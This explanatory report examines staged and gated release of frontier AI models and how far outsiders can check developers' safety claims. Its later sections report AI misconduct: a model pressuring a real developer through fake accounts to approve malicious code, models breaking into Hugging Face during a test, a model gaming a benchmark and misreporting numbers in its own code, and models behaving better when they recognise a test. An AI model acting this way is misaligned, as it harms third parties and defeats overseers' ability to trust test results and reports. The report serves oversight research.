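# Staged and gated release of high-risk technologies, and whether developers' safety claims can be verified

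## What is staged or gated release, and why are safety claims hard to check?

In a staged or gated release, the developer of a risky technology first offers a limited version, or admits only certain users, and widens access once the evidence looks good enough. In artificial intelligence (AI), most of that evidence comes from the developer. The company that announces its newest model is too dangerous for general release, or is now safe enough, also designed the tests, ran them, wrote them up and keeps the records. Outsiders have little evidence they can use to check the announcement. Checking is hardest for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable in existence.

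In a staged release, the developer makes a technology available in steps and uses evidence from each step to inform the next. Stability AI set out to release its image generator Stable Diffusion this way in 2022, first as a hosted service and then as downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In a gated release, only users who meet set conditions get access. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards (measures that block or limit harmful use) in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in those fields must apply to use Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

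Internal-only use means nobody outside the developer gets the system. Anthropic's staff heavily use a model more capable than Mythos 5 and known only as Model 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). 吕 (2026) reported in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the company had no plan to release it. Under open release, anyone may download the weights and run the model. The Chinese developer Zhipu released its open model GLM-5.3 on the day Anthropic disclosed Model 2.

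A release can be both gated and staged. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Mythos 5 went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with wider access to follow. Internal-only use may become more common. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies have been debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models publicly. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

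### GPT-2, 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI, then a small San Francisco research lab, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. It had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the uses that worried the lab: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code, and published a version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), no major research group was previously known to have kept AI work secret on safety grounds.

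OpenAI called its decision about releasing GPT-2 an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model. It wanted to limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to talk. Press coverage missed much of this. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI wasn't completely sure GPT-2 was safe, but had not meant journalists to believe the model was known to be dangerous.

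In May OpenAI released a 355-million-parameter version, began calling the plan a "staged release", and shared the larger versions privately with partners in AI and security. It released a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model, including its weights, in November.

OpenAI and its partners learned more about GPT-2's potential for misuse between releases. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles that GPT-2 had written and a person had selected, as a propagandist might. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In the August post releasing the 774-million version, OpenAI wrote that results like this made it more cautious. By November, the Cornell researchers had credibility scores for three sizes of the model: 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the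 full one. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. A terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute also fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on selected texts) and used it to generate propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, short of the 99.9% or better that the lab had estimated in August a deployed system would need. The gap matters because false alarms can outnumber correct detections when most text is written by people. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts were machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and machine text would flag 950 of them, along with 4,950 posts by people.

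OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse, while acknowledging that it could not be aware of all threats. It is hard to tell how much any of this evidence influenced the releases. In May, OpenAI had listed the factors it weighed, including ease of use, the likelihood of replication and signs of real-world use, but it named no result that would have stopped the next release. By November, others had published larger models, and OpenAI continued with its plan partly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

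Many machine learning researchers disliked the staged release of GPT-2, and some called it a media stunt. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that it slowed research "without actually having a real long-term safety impact", and Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Nvidia thought it was too early to withhold anything. An essay in The Gradient argued that suppressing access is appropriate only for certain kinds of dangerous technology, and that GPT-2 was not one of them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recalled that people in AI policy were mostly pleased because they wanted publication norms for risky research, even if this research was not especially risky.

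The critics' best evidence came from Brown University. In 2019, before OpenAI had released the full model, *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) reported that two master's students with no experience of language modeling had reproduced many of GPT-2's results with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They put their copy online. In *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), Cohen said that withholding the model held back countermeasures more than replication, since models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own output. But Hugging Face, an AI company, chose not to release its large GPT-2 model, and Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, dropped his plan to publish a replication after talking with OpenAI and others. So the delay gained some months of restraint from people who were willing to be persuaded.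 The lack of observed misuse does not settle whether those months were needed, because the model may have been harmless, the careful release may have prevented misuse, or misuse may have gone unseen.

Claims about GPT-2 were easy to check, though, because students could rebuild the model and, after November, anyone could download it. Someone who doubts a claim about a closed frontier model today can do neither. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* drew the comparison with GPT-2, including the charge of a "publicity stunt".

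### What developers claim, and where

AI developers make their safety claims mostly in three kinds of document. These claims are statements about a system's risks, its dangerous capabilities or the strength of its safeguards. A system card describes one model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework sets out in advance which capabilities call for which precautions. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A risk report presents an argument about a developer's models as a group, including some that it has not released. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and argues from numbered claims, the first of which is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

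The same company writes all three and can change the thresholds. The August report records changes to Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Public versions also omit some information. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had removed text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information, and that some external reviewers would see material withheld from the public.

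Developers make four kinds of safety claims: that a capability is present, that a capability is absent, that a safeguard works, and that they followed some process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has an example of each.

In it, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. To show that a capability is *present*, a developer needs a well-documented success and, if the claim is about helping people, a comparison with what they could do without the model. Outsiders can sometimes check the result without access to the model. For example, as Mills noted, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which other people can check.

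Anthropic also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. A claim that a model lacks a capability rests on failed attempts, but attempts can fail for other reasons. The testers may have prompted badly, lacked the right tools or stopped too early, or the model may have recognized the test and underperformed. Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may be aware of being tested more often, than the company believes.

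Even perfect testers can't rule out a low success rate. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate *p* could still, at the usual 95% confidence, be as high as the value at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n*. After three hundred straight failures, the success rate could therefore still be 1%, or ten thousand successes in a million tries. This bound also holds only if the test attempts resemble real ones, and a determined attacker will look for the approach that the testers missed.

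A claim that a safeguard works is often also a claim of absence. Anthropic wrote that it had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards, for Fable 5.1. The strength of that evidence depends on who attacked the model, how skilled they were and how long they tried. The safeguard also has to be switched on. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off the filter on dangerous biological information for about 50,000 outside contractors, across some 133 million exchanges, according to 吕, citing the August risk report. Laboratory tests of the filter would not have caught this fault, and normal monitoring missed it for almost a year because the same setting turned off logging. A later review found no evidence of misuse.

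The evidence that a developer *followed a process* is records, dates, terms of access and, ideally, the word of the other party. Anthropic states that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the new model's ability to automate AI research and reached findings consistent with Anthropic's. METR can confirm or deny that. But even if a process took place as described, the conclusion may still be in doubt. Anthropic had METR review part of its February 2026 risk report, which put the catastrophic risk from automated research and development at "very low". In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers, who had seen some non-public material, did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

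### Lemons and credence goods

Economists call a situation like this information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a transaction knows something relevant that the other cannot observe. George Akerlof gave the classic account in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), using second-hand cars. In a version of his argument with round numbers, cars are worth between $0 and $10,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, so they will pay only what an average car is worth to them. If all the cars are for sale, the average one is worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer. At a price of $7,500, owners who value their cars at more than that withdraw them. The average remaining car is then worth only $5,625 to a buyer, so more owners withdraw, and this continues until no cars sell.

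The same problem can arise when buyers cannot judge a system's safety, rather than a car's condition. A developer that spends months on testing and one that spends a weekend can publish similar safety claims. If customers and governments cannot tell the two developers apart, the careful one bears the cost of testing without reward. Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licensing can keep such a market working. Reputation surely helps in AI, but a guarantee is not much use against a catastrophe that the guarantor could never pay for.

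Buyers discover a used car's faults once they drive it, but there are some goods whose quality they cannot judge even after use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni named these *credence goods* in 1973. One example is a repair that may not have been necessary. A programmer soon finds out whether a model writes good code, but could use it for years without learning whether its biology filter would stop a competent attacker, or whether the filter was on.

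A developer's claim that a technology is "too dangerous to release" needs evidence as much as a claim that it is safe, because a claim of danger can also serve the developer. The 
common rule of trusting people when they admit something against their own interest therefore does not help much here. 吕 read Anthropic's disclosure of a stronger unreleased model and a higher risk rating, shortly before its stock market listing, as a signal to investors that the company was still at the frontier. That is an interpretation, and the disclosures may be accurate.

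Publishing more would help only up to a point. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether the developer softened or withheld bad results, and that some of the missing detail is legitimately confidential. They want independent auditors to see that detail, and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit justifies. At present, outsiders mostly have to ask developers for such information. In August 2026, US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic for the logs of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. According to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar (2026), the company replied without releasing them and did not address how often an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized container.

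### What gating takes away

Public use provides a rough check on a maker's claims about an ordinary product. Customers, journalists, academics and competitors all try it for their own reasons, and nobody can stop them from sharing what they find. Gated release excludes most of these people. The developer chooses the users who remain, and they could lose their access.

The public version of a gated model is a poor substitute for the underlying model when outsiders want to check safety claims. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it routed queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Members of the public who asked about those topics could learn something about the safeguard, but not what the underlying model could do. Vetted users of Mythos 5, for whom Anthropic had lifted some safeguards, could learn more about the model's capabilities, but only in the fields where they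 had been given access. When a developer uses a model only internally, no outside users can learn anything about it.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) noted that outside auditors with early access may believe they will lose it if they share unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, decide who gets early access.

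## How much of a developer's safety report can an outsider check?

When a developer gates a model or keeps it in-house, most outsiders can rely only on the developer's written report. Several researchers have examined such reports claim by claim. In the strictest count so far, outsiders could directly check about one in five claims using what the developers had published.

### Counting the checkable claims

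In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury (2026) took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators and asked whether a reader could validate each one using only the information released with it. On a six-field rubric, 21% of the claims were directly verifiable. Most of the others failed because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described the test procedure, or readers had no access to the test setting. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and the sample is small. About 13 claims passed, so even if the 61 were a random draw from all such claims, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 13% to 33%.

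Mahule (2026), in *From Claims to Compliance*, graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website that hosts downloadable models, and 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford University benchmarking project. On a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Mahule puts the overall share of well-supported claims between 33.5% and 42.8%, but that interval accounts only for sampling error, and another grader might have scored the same claims differently. The sample also differs from frontier AI, because anyone can download and test most models on Hugging Face, and the HELM reports come from a university.

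*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead examined how well reports describe the circumstances of a test. It scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine items, giving 2 for comprehensive reporting, 1 for minimal and 0 for none. The average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on the scope of the test (1.25) but badly on what access and resources the testers had (0.35) and on how the developer chose and paid them (0.15), which a reader would need to know to judge the testers' independence. Outside evaluators' reports did not reliably score higher than developers' reports. METR's three reports each averaged between 0.78 and 0.89, while Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 had the highest score, 1.44. The scores measure only openness, so a report that disclosed and justified a lack of outside review would get full marks for that item.

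These numbers can't be averaged or ranked because they measure different things. Chaudhury asked whether an outsider could check a claim, Mahule whether evidence supports it, and Staufer and colleagues whether the report describes the testing. A developer might document in detail a private test that nobody else can run, while a poorly documented claim about an open model may be easy to check by downloading the model. None of the three studies repeated the tests to see whether the results were right. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for scoring how completely developers report benchmarks, warns of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as proof of good testing.

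### Chemical and biological tests

The most detailed comparison covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts and drew up a checklist for reporting such tests. Its 28 criteria, some of them alternatives to one another, cover

- the threat the test is meant to measure,
- how the testers built and graded it,
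- elicitation, meaning how they tried to get the model's best performance,
- the results,
- a comparison, usually with human experts, and
- the developer's conclusions.

A report can earn full, partial or no credit on each STREAM criterion. If a detail is too hazardous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and still earn credit by publishing that body's statement. Like the audit cards, STREAM grades the reporting, not the quality of the test.

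*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025. For most tests, two analysts graded separately and all three authors settled the disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. Developers could improve a good deal by copying one another, since 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison were at least partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven. For example, none gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

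Omissions like these can mislead even when every published number is correct. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks for help with problems in laboratory protocols. The older o1 model also scored 59%, so o3 appeared no better at virology. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the VCT, recommends a version in which the model must find every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

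Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open, so the industry as a whole probably did worse. All three authors helped write STREAM, and they concede that reasonable people could grade some items differently. The three reports are now more than a year old, and the authors had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

### One claim, item by item

In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the VCT, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. The table applies the main questions in STREAM to that claim.

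| Question | What Anthropic reported | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What was the test? | Multiple-choice virology questions, some with images, relevant to known biological weapons | An example question and the number of questions |
| Which model took it? | An earlier "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests | A comparison with the final model |
| With which settings? | As in earlier system cards, apart from fixes to keep the tools working | The prompts, tools and computing budget |
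| What was the result? | 0.56, compared with 0.57 for Mythos Preview and 0.47 for Opus 4.8 | A margin of error and the number of runs |
| What was the threshold? | 0.221, the experts' average | Who the experts were, and how they took the test |
| What followed from it? | Some support for treating the model as able to help make known weapons | A score that would have changed the conclusion |

A reader can fill some of these gaps from other sources. SecureBio, for instance, has published a paper on the test. The experts' average comes from the harder version of the VCT, so the comparison would be unfair if Mythos 5 had taken the easier one. It isn't clear from Anthropic's card which version Mythos 5 took, but Reed and colleagues list the harder version for Opus 4, and Anthropic wrote that it had not modified the test since earlier cards. A reader therefore needs three documents to work out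 that the comparison is probably fair.

The uncertainty about the model version is harder to resolve. Anthropic expected the two versions to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities but had not compared them directly. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* noted that gating had made independent evaluation of Mythos 5 impossible, so outsiders could not make the comparison.

None of it matters much for this claim, because the score is two and a half times the threshold and only a very large error would bring it down to 0.221. The threshold is also no longer informative, since all four Claude models with scores in that passage at least doubled it.

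The same gaps would be far more serious in a claim that a capability is absent, such as Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5 could not replace the experts needed for a *novel* weapon. The company called that judgment much less clear than for earlier models and published some evidence against it. In an exercise on crop disease, two of three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed all three teams that included specialists. In support of its conclusion, Anthropic cited the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment, and it acknowledged that it couldn't test the model's biological designs in a laboratory. An outsider can dispute how the company weighed this evidence but can't find out whether better prompting would have produced better ideas.

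### Simula's reading of the same card

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reported that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, others on very large computing budgets or on settings that the public service does not offer. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

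Simula's sharpest criticism was that Anthropic had given safety regressions little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. By Simula's account, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Anthropic included in the card, found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic's launch post said that misaligned behavior was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". Both statements can be true, since they describe different tests and seven times a very low rate may still be low (Simula's summary gives the ratio but not the rates). But someone who read only the launch post would not learn of the increase.

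Simula's other two examples are a weaker defense against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) and worse handling of self-harm. On self-harm, Anthropic wrote in its executive summary that the models "perform similarly to our previous models" on several topics including user wellbeing, then acknowledged "some regressions" in the same paragraph. The figures appear much further down. Without the standing instructions that Anthropic uses in its chat app, Mythos 5 responded appropriately in 54% of extended test conversations, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview. Both figures have margins of error of 13 or 14 points, so the drop could be chance, although Anthropic's reviewers also thought the new model was slightly weaker. With the app's instructions, Fable 5 reached 96%. Anthropic disclosed the problem, but a business that builds on the model without those instructions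 would learn little from the summary about how large the problem is.

The evidence on prompt injection is less clear. According to the executive summary, Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on one outside benchmark, but it did worse than one of its predecessors on tests of coding and computer use, where it placed between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

Readers can at least check a card for consistency without access to the model. In the June summary, Anthropic rated its alignment risk (the risk from models acting against their developer's intentions) as "low", but in the body of the card it rated the risk "very low". Anyone who had read only the June summary would not have noticed a change when Anthropic announced in the card for Fable 5.1 that the risk was now "low rather than very low".

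Simula also objected to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying the user. Outside testers and customers could both mistake the safeguard's effect for a limit of the model. Anthropic replaced the safeguard two days after publishing the card and recorded the change in a changelog. Requests that trigger the new version go to an Opus model, and Anthropic's apps notify the user.

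Simula rated Anthropic above OpenAI and Google on two points. Anthropic gave more information about how its models compared with competitors' models, and about contamination, which is when a model has seen test questions during training, inflating its scores. But Simula complained that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated data.

### Late and missing reports

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, in late March 2025 without publishing a safety report. In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out that Google had promised such reports at the White House in 2023 and made similar commitments at a Seoul summit in 2024. These promises were voluntary, unlike the legal duties some governments have since imposed. Google told them on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and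 that a report was "forthcoming", but none had appeared a week later. The version that Reed and colleagues graded came out on June 27. That year, OpenAI also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. A late report can still help researchers, but by then the public has been using the model without it.

On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a system card only for Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author criticized this in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), where SOTA stands for state of the art. They had noticed the pattern when they mistakenly ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, at a cost of $6,000. Pro scored noticeably higher, and they could not compare its scores with anything OpenAI had published.

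According to a later correction to the post, Pro is probably the Thinking model with extra software around it, not a separate model. The software might make several attempts at a problem and select the best. One commenter suggested that OpenAI regards the combination as safe if the underlying model is. That is reasonable when the model is well below a dangerous threshold, but less so when it is close. OpenAI seems to have accepted this for GPT-5, when it ran biological tests on the Pro version because the model was near its threshold and repeated attempts can raise scores. Outsiders don't know whether it did the same for GPT-5.4 Pro.

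### Which reasons for withholding are sound?

The newest edition of Stanford's transparency index suggests that companies are disclosing less, though the comparison over time is rough. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, some of them stricter than before (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall must come from the stricter indicators and from companies new to the index. But new entrants cannot explain the drops at Meta, from 60 to 31, and Mistral, from 55 to 18 (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*). The index covers far more than safety, and companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models.

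In answers published in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic declined to name its main public datasets or the size of its training data, saying that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantage. This is a good commercial reason, since rivals could copy a training recipe, and a reader rarely needs the recipe to check a safety test. The exception is checking for contamination, which depends on knowing what the training data contained. Anthropic also said that naming the sources of its licensed data would not necessarily make its development more responsible. That seems fair, and it is a reason not to read a low score on the index as a sign of an unsafe model.

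The best reason for withholding details of weapons tests is that some could help an attacker, such as a full set of questions or a detailed account of how testers got the most out of the model. But developers also leave out details that wouldn't help anyone make a pathogen, such as the number of questions, the number of runs, the margin of error, the experts' scores and the exact model version. They can usually publish an example question too. Reed and colleagues recommend blanking out sensitive parts, such as the name of the pathogen, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. They make a similar point about contamination, that publishing a whole test may ruin it for future models but publishing one question does little harm.

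McCaslin and colleagues note that developers write these reports on tight commercial schedules. Lack of time explains many omissions but doesn't excuse them, because developers set their own launch dates.

Some details are too sensitive to publish, so readers have to trust whoever decides what to remove. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that when outside evaluators work inside a company, the developer should get narrowly defined rights to redact, while the evaluators keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affect their conclusions. METR came close to this in its Frontier Risk Report, which it could publish without approval from Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. However, it removed some supporting context without marking each omission. Under a weaker arrangement, the developer can withdraw and keep adverse findings private, so the public learns only that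 a review occurred.

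## Do developers' own test results hold up when others repeat them?

A well-documented test can still give a misleading result. In the best-known cases where outsiders got a lower score than the developer, the developer's score was real, but it had used more favorable settings than other people would or tested a version of the model that it did not release. A retest can expose both practices, but it helps much less with the newer problem that a model may recognize a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

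### Settings and versions

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly private mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch tested o3 when it came out in April 2025 and got about 10%. With nearly 300 problems, chance would change a score like that by only three or four points. TechCrunch's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied* (2025) reported Epoch's possible explanations: OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and the two tests used different sets of problems. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that had examined the earlier version of o3, said the released model was also different from the one OpenAI tested in December. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score close to Epoch's, but most people remembered the higher one.

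Computing power matters partly because it allows more attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight tries (1 − 0.9⁸), but this only helps if there is a way to pick out the correct answer.

In April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place rating for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Meta had entered an "experimental chat version", tuned for conversation, that it did not release. The version anyone could download ranked 32nd. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, so the claim was literally true, but LMArena said the company should have been clearer.

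*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the launch. If a developer tries many variants and reports the best score, that score will be too high even when all the variants are equally good. With 27 equal variants and a typical random error of 10 points in each rating, the top rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

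Both problems were still around in 2026, as with GPT-5.4 Pro's missing system card and the special settings behind some of Anthropic's best scores.

A benchmark can also inflate scores by accident, if a model can earn points without doing the work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Fable 5.2 on a task with known flaws from TerminalBench 4.0, a test for AI agents. The task was to speed up a program, and peralice raised the target to make it harder to reach. Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured, and tailored its code to the test's own examples. An outsider who repeated such a task without reading the model's code could get the same inflated score as the developer and conclude that the score was sound.

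### Retests that agreed

Developers and outsiders agree most easily on a test result when the outsider ran the test. When Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, it quoted a score of 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. ARC Prize had verified that score on puzzles it does not publish.

Agreement between developers' and outside testers' safety results is usually looser than a match in numbers. Anthropic, for example, called METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 consistent with its own, but this was Anthropic's summary of METR's work, and two different tests can be consistent without either confirming the other's numbers.

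In a better example, the shared result was bad for the developer. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer, uninvolved in the test, to approve malicious code. AISI and Anthropic both investigated and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 seemed to be an outlier on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness.

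The two organizations disagreed about why the newer models behaved better. Anthropic had found that biased reasoning was decreasing across its models and hypothesized that changes in training were responsible. The other explanation is that the newer models more often detected that they were in a test, so both organizations could accept the same result and still disagree about whether the models had become safer.

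Outsiders do not have the resources to repeat most tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that the pace of development and rapidly rising computing costs were straining the researchers who evaluate frontier models. Some tests are also dangerous to run. The week before that article, OpenAI's models autonomously broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. Anyone repeating the riskiest evaluations therefore needs secure facilities as well as money.

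### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A model can state this recognition in its output or reasoning text, or the recognition may show only in the model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) distinguishes this from *evaluation invariance*, the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. If a model were perfectly invariant, its test results would show how it behaves elsewhere even if it recognized the test. Anthropic asks for this kind of consistency in its written principles for Claude.

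An AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests. Realistic tests are hard to build, and small inconsistencies, such as a simulated tool returning implausible data, can reveal that a scenario is a test. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often recognize when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

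The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read what a model writes and count how often it mentions a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more than earlier models. The count is only a minimum, because a model can be aware of a test without always saying so, as Anthropic reported of Mythos 5. Reading may also become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an AI agent misbehaving and found many of them weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, recommends that developers keep models' reasoning text readable, since much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from it.

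A developer can also look inside the model. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator reviewed transcripts of automated behavioral tests using interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into readable form. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the tested model was treating the situation as a test. A score of 1 meant no sign, 2 to 5 meant weak evidence or awareness not linked to anything the model did, and 6 or more meant awareness linked to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema.

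In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported a much higher figure for a pre-release version of the same model, Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The two percentages are compatible because the tests were different and AISI counted cases where the model considered the possibility, while Anthropic counted only those where the awareness seemed to influence a choice. A careful model might routinely consider the possibility without believing it. But if a model raises it in nearly every test, testers will struggle to find enough runs where it didn't suspect a test to compare with the rest.

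Neither percentage measures how much better the model behaved because it suspected a test. To find that out, researchers have to change the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behavior changes. Yalvaçer describes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* how Anthropic has done this by suppressing the internal representations associated with being tested. If the model behaves worse afterwards, some of its good behavior depended on recognizing the test. A lack of change is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have missed some of the representations that matter. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

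Outsiders can't access a closed model's internals, but they can check whether it behaves differently when told it is being tested. peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, sometimes adding a line at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1 changed little, going from 57% to 53%.

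That is a large effect, but it comes from a single task and a couple of days' work. peralice chose the wording that had seemed most telling in earlier experiments and called the results very tentative. After a reader's comment, peralice also dropped a title that described the model as paranoid. The experiment gives little evidence of how often the model recognizes tests without being told.

Fable 5.2's good earlier results may be more worrying. On peralice's unfinished benchmark, it cheated in about 10% of runs on average, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. It seemed so honest that peralice at first blamed the remaining cases on faulty grading. Closer inspection showed that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers used in its own code. The independent benchmark had therefore been reassuring in the same way a developer's tests might be, probably in part because the model could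 recognize both.

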